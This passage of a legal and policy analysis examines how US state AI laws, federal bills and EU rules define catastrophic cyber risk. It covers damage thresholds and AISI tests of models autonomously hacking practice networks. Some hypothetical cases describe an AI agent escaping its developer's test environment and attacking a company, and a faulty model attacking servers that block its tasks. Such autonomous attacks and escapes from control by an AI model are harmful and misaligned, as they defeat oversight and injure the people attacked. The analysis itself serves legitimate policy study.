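Courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. Since the rest of the list consists of weapons that can kill thousands, a court might limit cyber weapons to programs that can do damage on a similar scale, such as a worm that disables hospitals across a country. It might instead count any code written to attack a computer as a cyber weapon. The broader reading seems slightly better, because the harm threshold already excludes small attacks.

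Even then, some assistance would stay outside the clause, which fits attacks poorly unless they depend on new malicious code. An attacker who enters with a stolen password and deletes the backups with the hospital's own administrative tools may never use a weapon. A model might help him choose a victim, sort the stolen files or negotiate the ransom, and none of that is help with the "development or release" of a weapon.

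The phrase about public availability raises a different problem. Anyone with an internet connection can use a popular chatbot, so a developer could claim that all of the chatbot's assistance is publicly available. The clause would then cover almost nothing except models that the public can't use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes assistance "not otherwise publicly available", which indicates that the sponsors meant help a person could not get without the model. The bill's exclusion for information available from a source other than a foundation model supports the same reading.

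Dropping "expert-level" widens the clause. A model might write a simple program for an obscure hospital device that is below expert level but that the attacker could not have found anywhere else. That help would count under the federal bill if it materially contributed to the disaster.

For attacks by the model itself, the FRONTIER Act keeps the states' approach and requires "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". It leaves out the states' third term, "supervision", but this probably changes little because supervision is a form of oversight.

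### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that representatives of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been offering members of Congress their own draft bill. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters account of that report published by CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds that the states use. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, or a cyberattack.

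Reuters mentioned no requirement that the cyberattack be unsupervised. If the draft bill has no such requirement, a risk could "stem from" a cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help, and the bill would be broader than the state laws on this point. But a short news summary is weak evidence of a legal definition, because a similarly short summary of SB 53 could easily leave out its condition about oversight.

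A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects proposals Anthropic published in June. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) lists "offensive cyber operations" among four categories of risk that developers should test for. Security specialists normally use that phrase for operations that people direct, which suggests that the category includes helping a person hack. But Anthropic also recommended a definition of catastrophic risk "in line with" SB 53's, which would exclude most such help. A developer could follow both recommendations by testing how much a model helps attackers but treating only unsupervised attacks as catastrophic. It is uncertain whether the drafters intended this.

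The June proposals would apply to developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, if the developers also met a revenue or spending test. That training threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, and it matches the figure above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A lower threshold could matter as much for hacking as a clause's wording, because it covers more of the models an attacker might use.

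Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. He was comparing the bills as a whole. Nobody can say which is stronger on assistance with hacking until Anthropic or a member of Congress publishes the draft's text.

### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

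The FRONTIER Act had made little progress. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee after its introduction on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes (Politico, cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

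Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January if they want to pursue it. The wording about cyber weapons could change before then. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that Trahan published a summary of her revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later.

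Her main reported change affects which definition would apply in California, New York and Illinois. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers on matters such as risk transparency and incident reporting, and Trahan's office said it targeted those three states' laws. Under the November version, stricter state laws would remain in force. If the federal definition still covered help with cyber weapons, developers in those states would have to comply with both the federal definition and the narrower state one.

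Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were preparing a separate bill on AI safety. The bill might not cover hacking. In a one-sentence post, Cruz described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The bill itself may define the risks more broadly, but the omission of hacking is conspicuous after the summer's incidents.

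*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because government is divided. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign approaches by the think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over seemingly small points of definition and scope have been serious obstacles to legislation.

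### Five cases

The differences are easier to see when the texts are applied to the same facts. All of the following cases are invented:

1. A criminal asks a model for code that exploits an unpublished flaw in hospital software. He runs the code himself.
2. A spy directs an agent against an electricity network. She approves each key step, including the choice of targets.
3. A criminal tells an agent to extort money from hospitals, launches it and never looks at it again.
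4. An agent breaks out of its developer's test environment and attacks a company while nobody is watching.
5. A model repeats an exploit that a researcher has already published. A criminal copies it and uses it against a hospital.

The grid is based on the assumptions that the damage in each case exceeds any applicable harm threshold, the model is large enough for the law to cover, and the developer could have foreseen the risk. The 2023 order and the European rules don't depend on a particular attack, so for them the grid shows whether the case illustrates the kind of ability or risk they describe.

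| Text | 1. Runs model's code himself | 2. Directs an agent | 3. Launches an agent and leaves | 4. Agent leaves a test | 5. Published exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State definition | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes | No |
| 2023 executive order | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act (2025 version) | Probably not | No | Probably | Yes | No |
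| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Probably | Depends on the tools | Probably | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The texts differ most clearly on the criminal who runs the code himself. The state definition leaves him out because he commits the cyberattack and the model only helps. The FRONTIER Act probably covers this case, since the exploit is new and the model helped develop it, but that depends on a court accepting that an exploit is a weapon. Under SB 1047, the remaining doubt is whether code counts as precise instructions. The European Code explicitly mentions exploit generation.

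The spy's approvals probably take the attack on the electricity network outside the state definition, even though her supervision may well make the attack more dangerous, because she can correct the agent when it makes mistakes. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap for directed agents but partly fills it with the clause on weapons. That clause probably applies if the agent writes new malicious code for the network's control equipment, but probably doesn't if the agent causes the same blackout with stolen passwords and free tools.

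The answer for the criminal who leaves his agent running is "probably" because it is unclear whether his opening order counts as meaningful human intervention. The 2025 RAISE Act also has a test for intervening human actors, which a developer with good safeguards might pass. SB 1047 avoids the problem because its critical infrastructure clause has no condition about oversight.

The agent that breaks out of a test environment is the easiest case for every text on attacks by models. The state definition and the FRONTIER Act cover it twice, as an unsupervised cyberattack and as an escape from the developer's control. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, whose writer disclaims any legal training, also treats such a breakout as an evasion of the developer's control. SB 1047's clause on crimes with limited oversight would apply, though its clause on critical infrastructure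 might not, depending on what the company does.

The published exploit falls outside nearly all of these laws and bills. The state definition, SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act all exclude information that is already public, though they define "public" slightly differently. Under SB 1047, the test was whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information, so an exploit confined to an invitation-only criminal forum would not have been public. It might be public under the state definition, which requires only that the information be publicly accessible somewhere other than a foundation model, but that is doubtful too. The European texts have no such exclusion, but the result is similar because repeating a published exploit doesn't significantly lower anyone's barriers.

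### Should a definition include assistance?

The best reason for a definition to include people who hack with a model's help is that they direct most of the AI-enabled attacks on record. Bengio and colleagues had found no unsupervised attacks before the incidents of July 2026, and even with those incidents counted, such attacks are the minority. A definition that leaves out human attackers makes developers look for the less common danger.

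Treating hacking differently from weapons is also hard to justify. When a model helps someone make a nerve agent, the person's supervision of the model makes no difference under any state law. The law treats the help itself as the danger. If lawmakers believe that hacking can kill on a comparable scale, as its place in the same definition implies, then expert help with hacking deserves the same treatment.

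One answer is that help with exploits is more often innocent than help with nerve agents. Few people need instructions for releasing a nerve agent, while thousands of security workers need exploits every day to prove that a flaw is real, test whether a fix works or persuade a manager to pay for one. A model can't reliably distinguish the hospital's own tester from the criminal in the first case, because both may send it the same request.

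A developer that has to treat assistance as a catastrophic risk may refuse more security requests. Those refusals would most harm the people with the fewest alternatives. A bank can negotiate special access to a model or hire specialists, but a hospital's two-person IT department would ask the ordinary version, get a refusal and leave its server unchanged. Many independent researchers would face a similar problem because they have no employer to vouch for them. Criminals, meanwhile, can switch to open-weight models.

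The burden depends on what the law requires once a risk meets the definition. If developers must only assess the risk and publish their findings, a broad definition does not force them to refuse anyone. Many already do the assessment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies that METR studied set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's potential to facilitate cyberattacks. "Facilitate" covers help to a human hacker, so a law that included assistance would largely require these companies to assess a risk they had already chosen to assess.

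The concern is more serious when officials can suspend a model, as the FRONTIER Act would allow if a catastrophic risk were imminent. Suspension takes the model away from the hospital's staff as well as from the criminals. It is a realistic prospect, since CNA reported that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Under a definition broad enough to include assistance, almost any model that is good at security work could become a candidate for suspension if someone could argue that it risked disaster.

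Two provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would soften this. An order could be limited to particular users, uses or means of access, so officials could in principle block anonymous customers while letting hospitals keep access. And when licensed outside assessors review the largest developers, they would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits, including the value of finding and fixing flaws, outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. But weighing many small repairs against a remote chance of one disaster would take a lot of guesswork, and the bill gives no method for it.

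Lawmakers could also protect defensive work directly. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee treats AI that would "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of an "offensive cyber weapon" as a security risk. It separately defines a protective purpose, which includes identifying, testing and mitigating such risks. The word "offensive" helps, because a court can at least infer from it that some security tools are not the target. But purpose is hard to verify from a chat, and the amendment's definition of an exclusive purpose allows no more than an insubstantial amount of other use. A tester who finds a flaw for one client and later sells a training course about it might struggle to meet that standard.

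Another objection is that the hacker, not the developer, should answer for the hack. New York's legislators gave this objection some weight in 2025 with their rule on intervening human actors. It is a strong argument about who should pay for the damage, but a weaker one about what a developer should look for before release, when there is no hacker to punish yet and the developer may be the only one who knows what the model can do.

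The case for including assistance looks strong for duties to test and disclose, which place little burden on defenders. It looks much weaker for a power to suspend models, unless the definition is narrow enough to exclude ordinary security work. SB 1047's combination of precise instructions and critical infrastructure is narrower than it first appears, but it would still cover a tester who asks for an exploit against a power company's software. The European wording is closer to the real concern because it is based on how much the model adds to what attackers could already do. Applying it requires evidence of that uplift, and a developer that measures uplift badly, or tests only novices, could reach the wrong answer even under the best definition available.

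## How much damage makes a cyberattack catastrophic in law?

In California, New York and Illinois, a single incident meets the harm threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A few cyberattacks have caused losses on that scale without AI. NotPetya, which spread worldwide in 2017, would probably meet the threshold on any reading of the three states' acts. Several other famous attacks would meet it only if a victim's lost business counts as damage to property, which the acts leave unclear.

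### How the limits work

The casualty and property-damage thresholds apply separately, so an attack that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries meet the casualty threshold. If the developer's activity contributed materially to the harm, the whole loss counts, including any part that can't be traced to the model.

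The acts don't define "serious injury". A stroke patient left disabled because the hospital's scanners were offline would surely count. A patient who spends two more months in pain waiting for a new hip is a harder case.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a lower dollar threshold. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million of damage from a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The cyberattack clause didn't limit the damage to property, so lost business had a better chance of counting. It also let investigators add up the losses from several attacks.

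SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with inflation. SB 53 has no such adjustment, so inflation will make its $1 billion threshold easier to reach. After 20 years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would buy what about $550 million buys today.

### Which losses are damage to property?

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so the hospital's laboratory records can be property even if every disk that held them still works. In contrast, a California appeal court decided in 2003 that an insurer need not pay a company that had lost its database, because the policy covered only physical loss and the company had lost no physical thing.

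Stolen money is the easiest loss to classify. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. That loss exceeds the limit whether or not repair costs and lost sales count. A ransom is also lost money, though ransoms are usually a small part of the total loss.

Repair costs should count too, since they are a usual measure of damage. If the hospital pays $1 million to wipe its machines and restore its records, it has suffered about $1 million of damage. If it also spends $3 million upgrading its equipment, that is an improvement and should not count as damage. Published loss figures often combine repair and upgrade costs.

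Computers encrypted by ransomware probably count as damaged, even though nothing is physically broken. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass against Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. Ransomware, unlike those emails, clearly impairs how computers work.

Copying data is harder to classify as property damage, because the owner still has the data. The law treats trade secrets as property, and a stolen one may lose most of its value once a competitor reads it. When a criminal copies patient records, the main injury is to the patients' privacy, which isn't obviously damage to anyone's property. The hospital also pays for lawyers and for letters to patients, but those costs are hard to describe as property damage.

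### Lost business and lost share value

The largest cost of a cyberattack is often business interruption, the income that a company loses while its systems are down. There are at least three ways to treat it under these acts:

- **Repairs only.** Destroyed or stolen property and the cost of restoring it count, but lost income doesn't.
- **Owner's losses.** Income also counts if the company lost it because its own systems were damaged.
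- **Everyone's losses.** Income counts even for suppliers and customers whose systems the attacker never touched.

The words "damage to, or loss of, property" do not easily cover income that a company had only hoped to earn. California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2019, when it rejected claims for lost earnings from businesses near a huge natural gas leak because they had suffered only economic loss, with no injury to people or property. The main federal hacking statute, by contrast, expressly includes revenue lost through an interruption of service in its definition of "loss", which California's legislators did not adopt.

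Those arguments are strongest against counting everyone's losses and weaker against counting those of an owner whose machines were damaged, because courts commonly compensate owners of damaged property for the time they can't use it. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. Counting the owner's losses therefore seems the best reading, but no court has ruled on the question.

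SB 53 provides that "loss of value of equity" is not damage to or loss of property, and New York's act has the same rule. If an attack costs a manufacturer $800 million in sales and its shares fall by $3 billion, the $3 billion doesn't count, but the exclusion doesn't settle whether the $800 million does.

A lawyer for a broad reading could argue that legislators needed to exclude share losses only if "intangible property" otherwise covered financial losses, and that they presumably left the other financial losses in. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September 2025 that the amendment "clarifies" the bill, which suggests that share losses were never meant to count. The exclusion also has a practical purpose. A share price falls partly because investors expect lower profits, so counting both the fall and the lost profits would count some harm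 twice.

The committee's staff added to the confusion by paraphrasing the limit as damage to "rights in money or property", which sounds broader than the enacted words. New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act used the same phrase, so the staff may have taken it from an older draft of SB 53. The paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of what the final text means.

### Testing the threshold on real attacks

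No frontier model carried out any of the following attacks. They are useful only for judging how large an attack has to be.

NotPetya began in June 2017, when Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself through company networks and wrecked machines around the world. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired*. That total is rough and has no published breakdown, but only a little over a tenth of it has to be property damage for the attack to count as catastrophic. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the attack hit some 40,000 of its computers.

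WannaCry, a month earlier, is a much less certain case. The self-spreading ransomware reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated losses of up to $4 billion, including lost business, while other estimates were in the hundreds of millions. Britain's health department later put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million (about $120 million). Most of that was for IT work after the attack, and about £19 million was for lost patient care. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, so the ransom collected can be far smaller than the damage.

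The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, has a better-documented cost. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, reported about $3.1 billion for that year, of which roughly $2.2 billion was the cost of responding and the rest was lost business. The response cost isn't all repairs, because it includes a rise in medical claims after the company suspended some of its usual checks on treatment. UnitedHealth also paid a $22 million ransom. If the company's own lost business counts as damage, little more than $100 million in repairs and ransom would put the attack over the limit. Without lost business, the published figures aren't detailed enough to show whether the attack exceeded it. They also leave out losses at hospitals and pharmacies that waited weeks for payment.

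Whether a cyberattack meets the legal threshold can depend on whether lost business counts as damage, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover is the clearest example. The carmaker stopped production for about five weeks after it was attacked at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades major cyber events, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Nearly all of that was lost production and sales, and the carmaker bore more than half of the total. The company reported £196 million in direct costs for the quarter to September, far below the threshold.

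In June 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors. Synnovis put its own costs at £32.7 million (roughly $40 million). Even with the death included, the harm would fall far below either limit.

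The grid applies the dollar limit on each view of lost business.

| Attack | Repairs only | Owner's losses | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| WannaCry | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly |
| Change Healthcare | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover | No | Probably | Yes |
| Synnovis | No | No | No |

The casualty limit would be harder to apply after an attack, because few deaths can be traced to it individually. A hospital can't always tell whether a patient would have lived if its laboratory had been working. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota, compared death rates among hospital patients before and during ransomware attacks. They estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. The acts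 require about that many deaths from one incident, but this estimate covers six years of separate attacks and doesn't identify which patients died because of them.

### When many attacks are one incident

The acts require more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Suppose criminals use AI agents to attack 1,000 small companies, and each loses $2 million. The losses total $2 billion, but they would meet the threshold only if at least 501 of the attacks counted as the same incident. Two incidents of 500 attacks each would not qualify, because each would cause exactly $1 billion in damage.

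Whether lost income counts as damage can also change the result. If it doesn't count, and it makes up half of each company's $2 million loss, all 1,000 attacks together cause exactly $1 billion in damage, just short of the threshold.

The acts don't define "incident", so courts might look at how they have handled the same problem in insurance, where policies often pay up to a fixed amount per "occurrence". After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two aircraft meant two occurrences. A jury found one occurrence for some of his insurers, who had agreed to wording that grouped losses from one cause or a series of similar causes. Another jury found two for a group of insurers whose policies lacked that wording. The lack of grouping language in SB 53 favours counting attacks separately, as does legislators' removal of "scheme, or course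 of conduct" from the July 2025 version.

Courts in California and New York could also reach different answers. In insurance disputes, California's courts usually count occurrences by the underlying cause of the harm, so one decision that injures many people tends to be one occurrence. New York's courts give more weight to how close the injuries are in time and place. In 2007 the state's highest court refused to treat thousands of asbestos claims against General Electric as a single occurrence, even though all of them alleged a failure to warn. These cases interpret private contracts and don't bind a court interpreting a safety statute, but they show that courts can disagree about which losses make up one "occurrence".

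A shared vulnerability is probably not enough by itself to make many attacks count as one. If a flaw in hospital software becomes public and 30 unrelated gangs exploit it over the next year, ordinary speakers would call those at least 30 groups of attacks. Many thefts can count as one attack when a single attacker uses one flaw in a short burst. In late May 2023 the Cl0p gang used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from many organisations within days. The victims eventually numbered more than 2,500, and people commonly refer to all the thefts as one hack. A poisoned software update is an even clearer case of a single attack, because the attacker acts once and the damage spreads from there.

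Swarms of agents also raise the question of whether many break-ins count as one incident. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI-enabled terrorism, warned in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* of "large-scale swarm-style attacks against important infrastructure or companies". If a thousand agents share their findings and pursue a common goal over one weekend, their break-ins look like parts of a single incident. The incidents are separate if a thousand customers each launch an agent for their own reasons, even if every agent runs on the same model.

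Agents that never communicate but fail in the same way fall between those cases. A developer might release an update that makes its model attack any server that blocks a task, and thousands of customers' agents might do so on the same day. The acts refer to an incident "involving a frontier model", and thousands of copies are still one model. The argument for counting these attacks as one incident is strong because they share a cause and happen on the same day, but it would be weak if the same fault caused one break-in a day for three years.

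### Is the threshold too high?

The Synnovis attack is a good argument for a lower limit. Most people would consider a cyberattack that cancels thousands of appointments and contributes to a death a disaster, yet a developer could foresee that its model might cause a hundred such attacks without having identified a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. AI may also raise the number of attacks more than the size of the largest one. An agent that costs a few dollars to run makes it profitable to rob companies that were once too small to be worth attacking. Total losses could reach many billions of dollars without any single incident coming near the limit.

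The harm threshold determines which risks developers of the most powerful models must assess, and a low one could cover ordinary hacking, which is already common. If the threshold were $10 million, almost any model that helps with programming could foreseeably contribute to an attack that counts. Developers would then write much the same assessment for every model, and officials would learn little from them. The Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" and listed the exclusion of losses in share value among the concessions to its opponents. A high threshold suits such a law. It would still provide some protection against smaller attacks, because safeguards that stop an agent from disabling a hundred hospitals will often stop it from disabling one.

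SB 53's billion-dollar threshold is easier to defend than its requirement that the damage come from a single incident. A billion dollars is a large but realistic loss, as NotPetya and Bybit show. The single-incident requirement, however, excludes a long campaign of small attacks, which cheap AI agents make practical. SB 1047's phrase "series of cyberattacks" would have covered such a campaign against critical infrastructure. Restoring "course of conduct" to SB 53 would also cover campaigns against other targets without lowering the casualty or damage threshold, but courts would have to decide how loosely connected the attacks could be.

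### Estimates of an AI-enabled attack on this scale

Nobody appears to have published a well-supported probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack will exceed these thresholds. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but does not estimate that probability. It studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and makes nine predictions about how it may happen. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the paper's thresholds for such an event came from frontier AI laws, though he described the financial one as "damages". He saw "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now".

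His reasoning was that the strongest closed models were superhuman at finding vulnerabilities and at persistent attacks, and that open-weight models trailed them by about six months. He therefore expected an open-weight model with similar hacking skills around Christmas 2026. That is a reason to expect more capable attackers, but we can't infer from it how much damage they will do. The definition also differs from the statutory one, since it covers only terrorism and not accidents, and "damages" could include lost business.

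*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the losses from AI disasters. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and requires most insurers that sell terrorism cover to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia, and a malware attack disrupts a large cloud provider, which restores service within a week. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI disasters, because existing war games describe what goes wrong without systematically estimating the losses. The Treasury's whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

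They give no cyber figure of their own. Their one large number, more than $240 billion, is for an attack on nuclear power plants. They concede that an AI disaster might be global and set off further disasters, which would make its damage much harder to estimate than that of a bomb at a known address. They answer that insurers already have to consider the effects of a large cyberattack, whoever or whatever causes it.

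In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR estimated that losing one of the top US cloud providers for three to six days would cost American businesses between about $7 billion and $15 billion. Most of that was lost income, so the estimate would need some adjustment before it could be compared with the statutory limit. Lloyd's and AIR also assumed that the outage would happen and did not estimate the probability that an AI agent would cause it.

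The missing probability is harder to estimate than the size of the loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Past cyberattacks are only a partial substitute for that data. The cases above suggest that someone causes a billion-dollar loss every few years, but they are a selection of famous attacks, and people planned all of them. A developer can use them to judge how bad an attack could be, but it needs evidence about what its own model can do to judge how likely the model is to contribute to one.

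## How much do AI models add to an attacker's ability in controlled tests?

By mid-2026, the best AI models could take over a small, undefended test network without human help. There is less evidence that they make human attackers more successful. In a randomised trial of 157 people, most of the gains from AI were too small to distinguish from chance, although participants used 2025 models, which newer ones have since surpassed.

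Researchers can measure what a model adds in several ways. They can have it attack a practice network alone and record how far it gets. They can compare people who have a model with people who don't, which is the only direct measurement of uplift. Or they can build a risk model, which uses test scores and expert judgement to estimate how many more real attacks would succeed with AI help. Each method can help a developer judge whether the risk of a model contributing to a billion-dollar incident is "foreseeable and material", but none gives the probability that this will happen.

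### What models can do alone

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range named "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an objective, and has to work out the steps itself.

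AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. At the end of the month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

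AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reported higher figures, with 3 complete runs for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 runs of the range. By then, four publicly released closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had completed it.

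| Model | Reported | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |
| The two best closed models (unnamed) | July 2026 | 6 and 7 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the models precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between GPT-5.5's two figures means little. But no model had finished the range before April, and several had by July, which is hard to explain by chance.

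These results bear on the cyber clause in the state laws because the range tests whether a model can attack without supervision. A developer whose model completes it can hardly call an unsupervised break-in at a weakly protected company unforeseeable. It is harder to say whether the risk of a catastrophe is material. An attack on twenty computers falls far short of the harm threshold, so the developer would have to judge whether the model could attack many such networks at once, or a single network whose failure would injure people. AISI also told the models to attack, so the results don't show whether a model would attack a network without being asked.

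AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of short exercises. In each one, the model must exploit a weakness in a practice system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then calculates the exercise length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

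The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software work. The estimate's weakness is that only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the exercises can't measure how much longer a task it could complete. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

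The trend makes future risks easier to foresee. If a model gets two-thirds of the way through a cyber range today, its developer has good reason to expect that within a year a successor will complete it. The trend is much weaker evidence of materiality, because a model that can work alone for twice as long won't necessarily do twice as much damage.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so how quickly these models catch up with closed ones matters a lot to defenders.

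AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It performed about as well on the short exercises as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but only as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the cyber ranges. AISI gave less weight to the range results because it has only a few ranges.

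DeepSeek V4-Pro was more uneven. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short exercises, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI couldn't tell whether open models stall on the ranges because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had scheduled for open-weight release by late July, narrows the gap further on some measures. It averaged 17 steps on the range, slightly more than Opus 4.6, which was only five months older. But the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, the strongest models wrote exploits that took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

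Stephen Casper predicted that an open-weight model with Mythos-like hacking skills would appear around Christmas 2026. This is roughly in line with the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, which gives August to November when counted from April. But AISI warned that the past gap doesn't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

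Open models can also be far cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest of these prices, an attacker can afford many failed runs.

Because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a short time, the developer of a closed model might argue that its model contributes nothing material, since criminals can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model. This argument has some force as a claim about marginal risk. But the developer couldn't rely on the definition's exclusion for public information, which doesn't cover what a rival model provides. And for several months after each advance, closed models can do things that no open-weight model can.

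### What people can do with a model's help

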